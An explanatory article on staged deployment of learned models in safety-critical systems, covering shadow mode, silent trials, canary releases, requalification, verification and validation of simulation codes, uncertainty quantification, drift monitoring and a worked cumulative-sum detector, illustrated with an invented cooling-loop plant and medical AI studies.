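# Staged deployment of learned models in safety-critical settings: advisory use, shadow mode and requalification

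## What do advisory use, shadow mode and requalification mean?

Staged deployment means gradually giving a learned model influence over a real system, and gradually withdrawing that influence when the model fails. A learned model gets its input-output relation from fitting data, whereas a simulation code solves equations that describe the physical system. Medicine, air traffic control and computer network operations all use staged deployment, under different names. In advisory use, a person sees the model's output and decides whether to act on it. In shadow mode, the model runs on live inputs and its outputs are logged, but the system's operators do not see or act on them. Requalification is the documented testing and approval that returns a withdrawn or altered model to operation.

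In a hypothetical plant, a learned model predicts the cooling loop's peak temperature over the next ten minutes, and makes a new prediction every ten minutes. The plant's engineers count a prediction as adequate if it is within 5 K of the measured peak. The model is nearly always that close in steady running, but in fast transients, such as when the heat load jumps, it predicts too low, by as much as 12 K. This matters because the prediction sets the pump speed, and a low prediction makes the loop look safer than it is.

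The fault barely affects the overall score. The model makes 1,008 predictions a week, so if two of them fall in fast transients and both are wrong, 99.8 per cent can still be adequate. An operator who looks only at that figure will trust the model. Focusing only on the two failures may instead lead the operator to delete it and lose a good forecast for nearly all of the week. There are several ways to keep the model while limiting what depends on it.

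A regime is a set of operating conditions in which the system behaves in a similar way, such as steady running or fast transients. The validation domain is the range of conditions in which engineers have tested a model against reality and found it adequate for a stated use. For the invented model, that might be heat loads between 40 and 100 per cent of full load, changing by no more than 2 per cent a minute. A regime can extend beyond the validation domain. For example, a steady load of 20 per cent belongs to the steady regime but lies outside this model's validation domain.

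### The stages

The possible uses of a model differ in who sees the output, who acts on it, and what happens if it is wrong. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a review of clinical models, starts from much the same questions about who will receive the model, what action follows, and how staff will manage errors.

| Stage | Who sees the output? | Who acts on it? | What happens if it is wrong? |
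|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Engineers and researchers | Nobody in operations | A study goes astray; the plant runs as before |
| Shadow | Evaluators, from the log | Nobody | The log gains an error |
| Advisory | The person who decides | That person, after weighing other evidence | Harm follows if the person accepts the error |
| Operational within limits | Operators or the control system, in approved regimes only | The same, without an independent check | The error reaches the plant, but only in approved regimes |
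| Full operational | Operators or the control system, in every regime | The same, without an independent check | The error reaches the plant unless a separate safeguard stops it |

The evidence a stage needs depends on the last column. Cunha, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering*, separate exploratory from operational use on this basis, because hypothesis generation and preliminary design can tolerate more uncertainty and less formal verification than a safety-critical system in service. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, which concerns image recognition during gallbladder surgery, ties the strength of evidence to how close the output comes to an irreversible surgical act. In the cooling loop example, a wrong temperature in a design study means repeating a calculation,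 while the same number sent to the pump controller can overheat the loop.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission based an early scale on who makes decisions. According to Nextgov's *Regulatory Agency Issues First Document Addressing AI in Nuclear Operations* (2022), Level 1 in the commission's draft plan put human decision-making first, and Level 4 left decisions to fully autonomous machines. Such a scale is useful for the upper stages, but it does not by itself distinguish a model in shadow mode from no model at all, since in both cases people decide as they did before.

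A model's deployment stage depends on how people use it, whatever the written procedure calls it. If the operators of the cooling loop set the pumps as the model recommends without checking anything else, the model is in operational use and needs the evidence required for that stage.

A model can also move down the table. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, on AI in reproductive and ovarian health, recommends suspending a system when required inputs are missing or when performance falls outside limits its operators set in advance. It also recommends having procedures ready for recalibrating the system and for rollback (returning to an earlier version). *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review, found repeated calls for rules on retiring models but little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire them in routine practice.

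A model can be at different stages under different conditions. The cooling-loop model could be operational in steady running, in shadow mode during fast transients, and exploratory for a larger loop that has not yet been built. In a similar case from medicine, *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* proposes that the silent phase should count how often patients fall outside the groups the model supports, and that later studies should examine abstention, in which the model gives no recommendation. A model that advises on some patients and abstains on others is at two stages at once. This works only if the regime is recognised in time, preferably from a measurement that does not depend on the model in doubt. In the invented plant, that measurement is the rate at which the heat load changes.

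### Shadow mode, canary releases and A/B tests

In medicine, shadow mode is usually called a silent trial. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, describe it as a stage between exploratory development and prospective clinical evaluation, in which the model runs on current patients in real time but the clinicians treating them cannot see its predictions. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* adds that no output may enter the medical record. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British project that met these conditions and then used the results to configure the system and prepare its safety documents.

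Shadow mode can also be used for software other than learned models. A project described on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, planned a shadow-mode demonstration of software that exchanges flight data between air traffic control centres. The software was to process all live radar, flight-plan and weather data without directly affecting traffic. The project treated "live trials" as a separate technique.

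Usage varies, however. In *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) identified 891 articles, of which 75 met their criteria, and found that researchers differed widely in what they called these evaluations, how they described them and why they ran them. They also found no formal guidelines for health settings. A research group called Project CANAIRI is developing some, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. Until a standard exists, readers who see the words "silent" or "shadow" should check whether the inputs were live and whether anyone able to act on the outputs could see them.

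Shadow mode differs from a test on stored or simulated cases because it uses live inputs. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) measured the difference this makes for software components that control embodied agents such as robots. New versions passed first through a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and then through shadow deployment. The sandbox caught 60 per cent of the detected faults and shadow deployment caught the other 40 per cent, including timing faults that the sandbox never exposed. This split need not hold for a cooling loop, but live data there also arrive late, incomplete or in an unexpected order, and a tidy test set does not reproduce this.

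The incumbent is the model, person or written rule now in service, and the candidate is the proposed replacement. If the plant runs its pumps by a fixed table, that table is the incumbent. In shadow mode, the incumbent still determines every decision.

In a canary release, the candidate model makes some of the live decisions. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (Pekár, Plný and Hynek, 2026) describes a gradual transition in which the new model first handles a subset of the traffic and takes on more if the early results are good. An A/B test also divides live cases between the incumbent and the candidate, but does so to compare them. *AI Application Operations* (2026), a framework for organisations that depend on data-driven software, defines an A/B test as an empirical comparison of several models, or of models with human decision-makers, and includes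 comparisons in simulated settings. With twenty identical cooling loops, a canary release would put the candidate in charge of one, while an A/B test would assign ten loops at random to each model and compare the temperatures.

Once a model goes live, its outputs take effect and a wrong one can do damage. For this reason, Bista (2026) calls shadow mode passive and A/B testing active in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook on learned control, and advises starting most safety-critical network deployments in shadow mode. The full sequence is held-out scenarios, simulator stress tests, replay in a digital twin (a simulated copy of the system), shadow mode, a guarded canary release and, once engineers have tested monitoring and rollback, full deployment.

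A passive model runs in open loop, meaning that its outputs do not affect the system it observes, whereas an active model runs in closed loop and does affect it. Suppose the cooling-loop model predicts a dangerous peak. In shadow mode the pumps run as before, and the measured peak shows whether the prediction was right. In operational use the pumps speed up and prevent the peak, so a correct warning looks like a false alarm. Some products depend so heavily on the closed loop that shadow mode cannot evaluate them. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an interview study of engineers, gives the example of recommender systems, where users cannot respond to shadow recommendations because they never see them.

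### Dataset shift and two measures of performance

Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it now receives. It can have ordinary causes, as it did in a silent trial that Kwong and colleagues ran. Their model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery for an obstruction. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's AUROC was 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data but fell to 0.50 on new patients in the silent trial.

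The new patients were younger, and the obstruction was more often on the right side, but giving the model age and side as extra inputs hardly helped. The larger cause was the file format. The original images were processed JPEGs, while the new ones were PNGs, some of them unprocessed. After the team converted the new images to JPEG, the AUROC rose to 0.85. The team then retrained the model on both sets of data and ran a second silent trial on further patients, which gave an AUROC of 0.91. A fall as large as the one in the first trial is unusual. In *DEPLOYR*, a framework for running models inside the electronic medical record, a silent trial of twelve models gave AUROCs generally several percentage points below the retrospective ones.

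The person on duty can judge how far to believe an alarm from the model's positive predictive value, the share of positive predictions that turn out to be right. AUROC can't be used for this because it measures ranking. If the cooling-loop model raises 40 overheating alarms in a month and the loop would have overheated in 10 of those cases, the positive predictive value is 25 per cent. *Accelerating health system innovation* describes the stage-gate process at Duke University's health system, which checks positive predictive value together with workload measures such as the number of alerts per shift.

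The two measures can move in opposite directions, as they did in the kidney trials. In the first silent trial, the model marked every kidney as obstructed. Since 136 of the 523 kidneys were, its positive predictive value was 26 per cent, while its AUROC was no better than chance. In the second trial, only 75 of 711 kidneys were obstructed. The repaired model found 97 per cent of these and correctly cleared 54 per cent of the rest, which works out to a positive predictive value of about 20 per cent. The repaired model was better, but its positive predictive value was lower because obstruction was much rarer among its patients. Comparing positive predictive values between two periods or regimes therefore requires knowing how common the event was in each.

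### One circuit of the cooling-loop model

The following events, like the plant, are invented. The model starts in full operational use. One afternoon the heat load jumps, the measured peak exceeds the prediction by 12 K, and an independent temperature limit shuts the loop down before anything breaks.

The engineers restrict the model the same day. Whenever the heat load changes by more than 2 per cent a minute, a switch now transfers control of the pumps to a fixed rule, which runs them at full flow. This rule is the fallback, a simpler and already qualified procedure that takes over when the engineers do not trust the model. It wastes electricity, but they know how the loop behaves under it. The model still controls the pumps in steady running, so it is now operational within limits.

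During transients, the model continues to predict in shadow mode. Because pump flow is one of its inputs, its predictions still apply to the loop as it actually runs. After three months the log contains 26 transients, and in 19 of them the model's prediction was too low by more than the tolerance. Errors that all have the same sign suggest a systematic cause, which the engineers find in the training archive. The archive stored ten-minute averages, which remove the peak of a transient but make little difference in steady running, where the mean and the peak are almost equal.

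They retrain the model on records taken every second. *AI Application Operations* lists retraining as an ordinary part of preparing a model for service, but retraining alone produces only a candidate. The candidate has to be compared with what it would replace, which is the old model in steady running and the fixed rule in transients. It could do better than the rule in transients and still do worse than the old model in steady running, which the old model handled well.

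To requalify a model, engineers write down the pass mark before they look at any results. They test the candidate on transients kept out of the training data, then run it in shadow mode during new transients. A reviewer who did not help build the model signs a document that names the version, the tolerance and the conditions under which the approval holds.

The candidate replaces the old model in steady running. In transients it returns first in advisory use, where the operators see its prediction but the fixed rule still runs the pumps. Some months later it takes over the pumps for load changes of up to 5 per cent a minute, the fastest rate included in the tests. The fallback still takes over for faster changes, so the model ends the cycle one stage below where it began.

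## How are simulation codes kept valid, and what differs for a learned model?

Engineers take a simulation code through verification, validation and uncertainty quantification (VVUQ) before an operator relies on it. Verification checks that the code solves its equations correctly. Validation checks that the results match reality closely enough for a particular use, and uncertainty quantification estimates how far off a prediction may be. Nuclear engineers have studied the uncertainty of their physical models since the late 1980s but have done much less of this work for learned models, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* (Wu, Moloko and colleagues, 2025).

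### The VVUQ cycle

The cycle starts with engineers stating what they will use the code for, including which quantity they need, under which conditions, and how accurately. They do this because a code can be good enough for comparing two pump designs but too rough for setting a temperature limit. Suppose the invented plant also has a simulation code that solves the equations for heat and flow in the cooling loop. Its engineers need the peak temperature to within 5 K during load changes of up to 5 per cent a minute.

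Code verification is the search for programming mistakes. One common technique is the method of manufactured solutions. Engineers choose a temperature curve, use the equations to work out which heat source would produce it, then run the code with that heat source and compare the result with the curve. The two never match exactly, because the code divides space and time into finite steps, but the error should shrink at a predictable rate as the steps get smaller. With a second-order method, halving the step should divide the error by four. If two successive halvings take the error from 8 K to 4 K to 2 K, instead of from 8 K to 2 K to 0.5 K, either the code has a bug or the steps are still too coarse for the predicted rate to apply.

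Solution verification checks the code's numerical error on the real problem, whose exact answer is unknown. Engineers solve the problem on successively finer grids and use Richardson extrapolation to estimate the remaining error from the differences between the solutions. Suppose the code gives a peak temperature of 618 K on a coarse grid and 612 K on a grid twice as fine. For a second-order method, the error left in the finer solution is about (618 − 612) / (2² − 1) = 2 K.

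Most codes then need calibration, because some of their inputs are impossible to measure directly. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a glacier in Greenland. Nobody can measure the friction between the ice and the ground over the whole glacier, so modellers choose the friction values that best reproduce the observed surface speed.

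Validation needs different data from calibration, since the measurements used to set the friction cannot also test it. In the glacier example, the calibrated model has to predict how fast the grounding line (where the ice lifts off its bed and begins to float) moved at the start of this decade. For the cooling loop, the engineers would impose a known jump in heat load and measure the peak. A test in steady running would be cheaper, but they would learn very little about transients from it.

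Someone then has to decide whether the code is adequate for the stated use. Jakeman and colleagues point out that passing the validation tests does not settle this, because the conditions of use often differ from those of the experiments. The glacier model is meant to forecast how much ice will remain in 2100, and no measurements from 2100 exist. The engineers therefore have to carry every uncertainty they know of through to the final prediction and decide in advance how much uncertainty they will accept in it.

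The decision to rely on a simulation code is valid only while the evidence behind it still applies. Engineers have to repeat verification for each new version of the code. Replacing a pump in the plant doesn't change the code, but it may make new calibration and experiments necessary. New plant data may also show that an old validation test was too easy.

### A worked validation

The engineers of the invented plant run their test. The code gives a peak of S = 612 K, and the thermocouples give D = 600 K. The comparison error is E = S − D = 12 K, but some of that may come from the grid, the inputs or the thermocouples, with the physics in the code being sound. The usual arithmetic for separating these, which the American Society of Mechanical Engineers sets out in its standard V&V 20, combines three uncertainties. They are u_num for the numerical solution, u_input for inputs such as the flow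 rate, and u_D for the measured peak. If the three are independent, their squares add:

u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

With uncertainties of 2, 5 and 4 K, u_val is √45, or 6.7 K. The engineers double this (a coverage factor of 2) to get about 95 per cent confidence, assuming the errors are normally distributed. They conclude that the model's own error is 12 ± 13.4 K, or between −1.4 and 25.4 K.

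That range is too wide to show whether the code meets a tolerance of 5 K. Even if the code had predicted exactly 600 K, its error could still have been as large as 13.4 K in either direction. For this experiment to show that any code meets the tolerance, u_val would have to be 2.5 K or less, even with perfect agreement.

The formula also shows where to spend money. The inputs contribute 25 of the 45 units under the square root and the grid only 4, so a finer grid could bring u_val down to 6.4 K at best. If the engineers instead buy better flow meters and thermocouples and cut the input and measurement uncertainties to 2 K each, u_val falls to 3.5 K. The same 12 K difference then gives a range from 5.1 to 18.9 K, which means the code has clearly failed.

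However, where it has failed, it has predicted temperatures that were too high, which makes the loop look more dangerous than it is. An operator might accept that for a safety limit, even though it reduces output. The learned model's predictions were 12 K too low in fast transients, which no operator could accept.

### A numerical trigger for re-examining a code

US reactor regulation has long accepted codes that overestimate temperatures. 10 CFR 50.46 covers calculations of accidents in which a reactor loses coolant through a broken pipe. The calculated temperature of the cladding, the metal tube around the fuel, must not exceed 2,200 °F (about 1,204 °C). Operators may use a realistic model with an estimate of its uncertainty, or one with features prescribed in an appendix to the rule. A 1988 notice in the Federal Register called the prescribed methods "highly conservative" and said real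 cladding temperatures would be much lower than calculated.

The same rule sets a threshold for re-examining a code. *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, in the eCFR (the continuously updated online version of the federal regulations), defines a change or error as significant if it moves the calculated peak cladding temperature by more than 50 °F (28 K) from the last acceptable model. Smaller changes are also significant together if their absolute sizes add up to more than 50 °F. For example, if one correction raises the peak by 30 °F and another lowers it by 25 °F, the net change is only 5 °F, but the sum is 55 °F, which crosses the threshold. Adding absolute sizes is sensible because two errors that cancel in one accident may add up in another.

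The operator must then report to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within 30 days and propose a schedule for reanalysis or other action. It must report smaller changes that affect the temperature at least once a year. Crossing the threshold does not by itself take the code out of use, but if the corrected calculation exceeds a limit such as 2,200 °F, the operator must propose immediate steps to show that the plant complies or to make it comply.

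The rule defines the model to include the computer programs, the assumptions, the input values and the procedure for handling inputs and outputs. By that definition, changing the image format that ruined the first silent trial of Kwong and colleagues' kidney model would be a change to the model.

The threshold measures how far a calculation has changed, not how far it is from reality. A code that has been wrong by 80 °F since its approval will never trigger it unless somebody finds the error. The rule therefore complements validation but cannot replace it.

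The NRC is rewriting many of its regulations in 2026 under an executive order of May 2025. The 50 °F threshold was still in force on 17 July 2026, in a section last amended in 2007. The NRC's main proposal so far, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, lists no change to the threshold among its major provisions. A second proposal on reactor licensing is open for comment until 9 November, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regs Get a Speedy Green Light for Reactor Reviews*, so the final wording of the reactor rules is not settled.

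The first proposal would, however, change how operators may replace their methods of analysis. At present, an operator generally needs a licence amendment to depart from a method described in the plant's safety analysis report, unless the results are conservative or essentially the same, or the commission has already approved the new method for that purpose. Under the proposal, an operator could make such a change without first seeking approval if the commission had approved its VVUQ programme for the method in question and the new method met the programme's criteria.

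The NRC argues that reviewing every model separately discourages operators from adopting better ones. It also rejects a single programme for all methods, because the physics and the uncertainties vary too much between reactor types. Approving a process instead of each version could suit learned models, which their owners may retrain every few months, but the process would need criteria that work for such models.

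### What carries over to a learned model

Jakeman and colleagues offer 16 recommendations for learned models of physical systems, which they present as the start of a discussion, not a checklist. Four are about defining the problem, two about verification and three about validation. An engineer who works with simulation codes would recognise most of these nine: state the purpose, specify the conditions, test on simple problems and then on realistic ones, calibrate, validate on independent data, and quantify the uncertainty.

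The other seven recommendations cover what the paper calls continuous credibility building, and several have no close equivalent for a code. Developers should document where the training data came from and how they processed it. They should report how they chose the hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the number of layers) and how much the results depend on the random start of training. They should also compare the model with good alternatives, including conventional codes, which developers often do badly. Jakeman and colleagues cite a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 76 papers that applied machine learning to the equations of fluid flow, 79 per cent of which claimed superiority over weak baselines.

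Verification is the hardest part to carry over. A learned model fitted to plant measurements has no governing equation, so its developers cannot manufacture a solution to test it against. (A learned model that imitates a simulation code is easier to verify, because its developers can run the code and compare.) For most neural networks, there is also no theoretical rate at which the error should fall as the data grow. The error often levels off because training has reached a local optimum instead of the best available solution. If the cooling-loop model stalls at an error of 3 K, the engineers cannot tell from that alone whether the cause is a bug, too few records or an unlucky training run.

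Even without a convergence theory to test against, developers of a learned model can generate artificial data from a model whose parameters they know and check that training recovers those parameters. They can also repeat the training with different samples and random starts, and report how much the error varies. Some simpler kinds of learned model, such as Gaussian processes, do have a convergence theory. Jakeman and colleagues consider the usual practice of reporting a single score on held-out data insufficient because it does not show how the error changes with more data or a larger model.

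Engineers and machine learning developers use the word "validation" differently. In machine learning, validation data are the records that developers use to choose hyperparameters. Validation in the engineer's sense is closer to the final test on held-out data, but that test is often a weaker check because the held-out records usually come from the same source as the rest. If the invented plant's engineers had set aside a tenth of their archive of ten-minute averages for testing, those records would also have lacked the peaks, and the faulty model would have passed.

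### Uncertainty in a learned model

Wu and colleagues list five sources of uncertainty in learned models. The examples in the table are invented.

| Source | How it could appear in the cooling-loop model |
|---|---|
| Noise in the data | Two thermocouples at the same spot differ by 1 K |
| Coverage of the data | The archive holds thousands of hours of steady running and a few dozen fast transients |
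| Extrapolation | The heat load changes by 8 per cent a minute, and no training record exceeds 5 |
| Imperfect architecture | The network is too small to represent the delay between heat load and temperature |
| Randomness in training | Two copies trained on the same records predict peaks 3 K apart |

For a simulation code, engineers can often estimate the parts separately, as in the worked validation above, and then reduce the largest. For a learned model, the five sources in the table overlap, and usually only their combined effect can be measured. The several methods of measuring it give different results.

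Wu and colleagues trained networks to predict the neutron flux along fuel assemblies in SAFARI-1, a research reactor, and compared three methods of estimating the uncertainty in the predictions. Monte Carlo dropout repeats each prediction with random parts of the network switched off. A deep ensemble trains several copies of the network from different random starts. A Bayesian neural network replaces each fixed weight with a probability distribution. All three followed the measured flux closely, but the ensemble gave the narrowest 95 per cent bands and dropout the widest. The researchers warn that the ensemble may understate the uncertainty where the flux varies widely, and that dropout may overstate it in stable regions. If an operator sets a safety margin from such a band, the margin will depend partly on the method chosen.

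Agreement between copies of a model also cannot reveal a fault in the training data they share, because the spread of their predictions measures the randomness of training. If the plant's engineers had trained ten copies on the archive of averages, all ten might have predicted nearly the same peak, 12 K too low.

Conformal prediction avoids some of these difficulties and works with any model. In the simplest version, engineers measure the model's errors on cases kept out of training, find the width that would have covered, say, 95 per cent of them, and put a band of that width around every new prediction. The band will contain the true value at least 95 per cent of the time on average, provided the new cases come from the same mixture of conditions as the held-out ones. When Wu and colleagues tried this on artificial data whose uncertainty they knew, the overall coverage was good, but the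 band was too wide where the uncertainty was small and too narrow where it was large.

The same thing would happen in the cooling loop. From a week of 1,008 predictions, the method takes the 959th smallest error as the half-width of the band. The two errors from fast transients rank 1,007th and 1,008th, so they do not affect the width. The band might be 2 K either side and cover just over 95 per cent of the week while missing every fast transient. Some versions of the method widen the band where a second model predicts larger errors. In the test on artificial data, one such version and the deep ensemble came closest to the true uncertainty. But the second model also has to learn from examples, and the plant produces few transients.

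### Extrapolation and retraining

Little constrains the output of a purely data-driven model outside its training data. A simulation code that conserves energy when load changes by 5 per cent a minute still conserves it at 8 per cent, although its friction formula may no longer apply. A network fitted to the slower changes can return almost any value at the faster rate. Jakeman and colleagues say researchers have made progress in estimating extrapolation error when a less reliable component is embedded in trustworthy physical equations. For purely learned models, Jakeman and colleagues see no reliable way yet to estimate the error caused by the model's structure.

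When a programmer corrects the friction formula in the plant's simulation code, a reviewer can read the changed lines, see which calculations use them and rerun the tests for those calculations. Retraining a network, by contrast, normally adjusts all its weights together, so new records of fast transients can unintentionally change its predictions for steady running. Software engineers often measure what share of a program's lines their tests have run, but Jakeman and colleagues note that this figure means less for a learned model, because each training run learns the decision logic afresh. Tests of separate parts are also less useful, so more of the evidence has to come from testing the whole model.

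One such test could follow the 50 °F rule. The plant's engineers could keep a fixed set of cases, run the old and the retrained model on all of them, and investigate if any prediction moves by more than, say, 2 K. The US rule applies only to the limiting transient, the accident with the highest calculated temperature. A retrained model's prediction for that case could stay the same while others shifted, so the set would have to include every regime in which the model is used. Passing would show only that the model had not changed much, which is not enough for approval.

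### Codes are tuned and stretched too

Simulation codes depend on data as well as physics. The friction values in the glacier model come from fitting, much as a network's weights do. Wu and colleagues say that input uncertainties in nuclear engineering have usually come from "expert opinion" or "user self-evaluation", so the figure of 5 K for u_input in the worked validation might be somebody's guess. They add that numerical error and missing physics are often hard to separate in practice.

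Simulation codes can also fail in one regime. One example from Wu and colleagues is a fuel code with incomplete physics, which cannot fully reproduce the burst of gas that fuel releases during a power transient. For an operator, this is much the same problem as the hypothetical learned model's, even though the code is built on physical equations.

Simulation codes extrapolate too, as learned models do. Jakeman and colleagues cite an engineer, Schwer, as saying that people originally built models to make predictions where experiments could not or would not be done. Loss-of-coolant calculations are a clear example, since nobody will break the largest pipe of a working power reactor to check them. Engineers rely instead on smaller experiments, physical reasoning and a wide margin.

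Simulation codes and learned models also increasingly depend on each other. The European weather centre ECMWF runs both, and many engineers use a fast learned model in place of a slow code when they need thousands of runs to estimate the code's uncertainty. Wu and colleagues found that most earlier nuclear studies that did this left out the learned model's own error, so their estimates of the code's uncertainty were incomplete, and readers might not have noticed that a learned model was involved.

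For tuning and extrapolation, simulation codes and learned models differ largely in degree, but the difference is important. A code with six tuned parameters has far fewer ways to fit bad data than a network with 100,000 weights. Its parameters also have physical meaning, so an engineer who sees a negative friction coefficient will know that the fit has gone wrong. The engineer can't check a single network weight this way. Because physical reasoning provides less support for a learned model, its validation has to rely more heavily on direct tests in each regime where people will use it.

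In the invented plant, the engineers might reasonably use the simulation code for load changes slightly faster than any they have tested, with a wider margin and a written argument for why the same physics still applies. They have no comparable argument for the learned model, so the plant switches to the fixed rule at the limit of the conditions in which the model was tested.

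## When should a learned model be withdrawn from a regime, and what may it still do?

In the invented plant, it took a shutdown before the engineers restricted their learned model. They could have found the fault earlier by sorting their test results by regime. Suppose they had run 1,000 tests before the model went live:

| Regime | Tests | Failures | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady running | 950 | 10 | 98.9% |
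| Fast transients | 50 | 20 | 60% |
| All tests | 1,000 | 30 | 97% |

The overall score of 97 per cent mostly reflects steady running and depends on the mix of tests. If one test in five were a transient, the same model would score 91 per cent. A drop in the overall score from one year to the next may therefore mean only that the plant changes load more often.

With 50 transients, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the pass rate runs from about 46 to 72 per cent. Even the top of that range is far below the rate in steady running, so the engineers can act without more tests. If they had run only five transients and two had failed, the pass rate would again be 60 per cent, but the interval would run from 23 to 88 per cent. They could not then show whether the model works or fails in transients, and being unable to show that it works is reason enough to keep it out of operational use there.

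The engineers should define the regimes before they look at the results. If they split the tests into twenty groups afterwards, one group may well look bad by chance.

Averages hide failures in real models too. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied a classifier that detects 14 conditions in chest X-rays. When they changed the share of patients from particular hospital sites, the scores averaged over all conditions moved by less than 3 per cent, but the scores for individual conditions were more sensitive.

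### Four signals in operation

Once a model is live, engineers can monitor how far its inputs lie from the training data, how much the members of an ensemble disagree, how large its errors are, and what users complain about.

Distance from the training data is the earliest signal available, because engineers can calculate it before anyone uses the prediction. For example, they can immediately detect a load change faster than any in the training records. They can also test statistically whether a batch of recent inputs comes from the same distribution as older ones.

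Kore and colleagues tested for data drift in 239,235 chest X-rays taken before and after COVID-19 reached a hospital group in Ontario. A test that combined the images with the classifier's outputs detected the change after a delay, even though the classifier's average AUROC stayed about the same.

The tests were also more sensitive to changes in some age groups than in others. A 5 per cent increase in patients aged 18 to 35 triggered a test, but patients over 65 had to increase by 30 per cent, and the researchers could not explain why. With 4,000 images, which a small clinic might need months to collect, the test detected a 40 per cent increase in male patients. With 500 images, it missed every increase they tried.

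A drift monitor can raise an alarm over a change that does not affect the model's output. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) showed this with two X-ray classifiers. The last layer of such a network ignores some directions in the features that the earlier layers compute. The researchers shifted the features only along those directions, so the outputs stayed the same to about 13 decimal places. A monitor on the features raised an alarm in all six trials, and a monitor on the outputs raised none.

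When the researchers altered the images themselves, signals based on the outputs better predicted how much the classifiers' probabilities would worsen. A signal based on the features best predicted two other measures of harm. Both classifiers had fallen short of the accuracy target set in advance, so the ranking of signals may not hold for more accurate models, but the demonstration with unchanged outputs does not depend on accuracy.

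Errors can also arise with no visible shift in the inputs. The transients that the invented model got wrong resembled ones in its faulty archive, so a distance monitor would not have flagged them. Another cause is concept drift, which *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) defines as a change in the relationship between inputs and predictions. In the cooling loop, for example, scale might build up in the heat exchanger, so that the same load and flow produce a higher peak.

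Disagreement within an ensemble is nearly as quick to obtain as distance. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* describes an ensemble that monitors a tool for detecting bleeding in brain scans. Copies trained on the same data share its faults, so an ensemble is more useful if its members differ in data or design, though even then they may all miss the scale in the heat exchanger.

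The model's error against later measurements is the most direct signal, but it arrives late. The cooling loop supplies the true peak within ten minutes, but in hospitals, as *Validation is not enough* points out, the true outcomes are often delayed, incomplete or influenced by the use of the system. Kore and colleagues suggest using a cheap drift alarm to decide when to pay experts to label new cases. There is some evidence that acting on drift alarms helps. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, a study of 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals, found that updating models when an alarm sounded improved their performance during the pandemic.

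User complaints can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) recommends that hospitals give frontline staff a way to report suspected dataset shifts to a governance committee. But complaints are biased towards errors that annoy people. A nurse will notice twenty needless alerts in a day but may never learn that the model failed to raise an alert for a patient who needed one.

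The remedy depends on the cause, which none of these signals identifies. Finlayson and colleagues cite a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that deteriorated suddenly when the hospital changed its data management software. As with the kidney model, changing the inputs fixed the problem, and the model then worked with both the old and the new software. If a fallback is ready, it makes sense to restrict the model first and look for the cause afterwards.

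### The cumulative sum, a detector in full

A small, lasting error is hard to see in single predictions because it is no larger than their ordinary scatter. The cumulative sum (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the evidence:

C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + x_t − k), starting from C_0 = 0, with an alarm when C_t exceeds h.

Here x_t is the number of standard deviations by which the latest error exceeds its usual average, with both figures taken from the model's usual errors. Subtracting the allowance k at every step keeps ordinary scatter from building up. The sum never falls below zero, so a long run of good predictions cannot offset later bad ones. Bourazas (2026), in the university lecture *Statistical Process Control*, sets k at half the shift that the user most wants to detect, which gives the shortest delay for any chosen rate of false alarms.

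Suppose the cooling-loop model's errors in steady running average zero with a standard deviation of 2 K. The engineers want to catch a lasting error of 2 K, so they set k = 0.5, and choose h = 3.5. They take one prediction a day and subtract it from the measured peak, so a positive error means the loop ran hotter than predicted. Scale begins to affect the heat exchanger on day 5.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
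|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error (K) | 1 | −2 | 3 | −1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| x_t | 0.5 | −1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| C_t | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |

The alarm sounds on day 10, although all ten predictions were within the 5 K tolerance and a count of failures would still be zero. The last day on which the sum was zero gives an estimate of when the trouble began, here just after day 4.

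A lower h gives earlier alarms but more false ones. The table below uses the thresholds Bourazas lists for k = 0.5, with delays calculated from an approximation in the same lecture.

| h | Average days between false alarms | Average days to detect a lasting 2 K error | Average days to detect a lasting 1 K error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 50 | 5 | 11 |
| 3.5 | 200 | 7 | 22 |
| 5.1 | 1,000 | 10 | 39 |

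Raising the threshold from the lowest value to the highest makes false alarms twenty times rarer and only about doubles the delay in detecting a 2 K error. That is worthwhile unless each day of delay is very harmful. A tool from the US Food and Drug Administration, described in a conference abstract published by SPIE, calculates the settings and the expected delay from an acceptable false-alarm rate.

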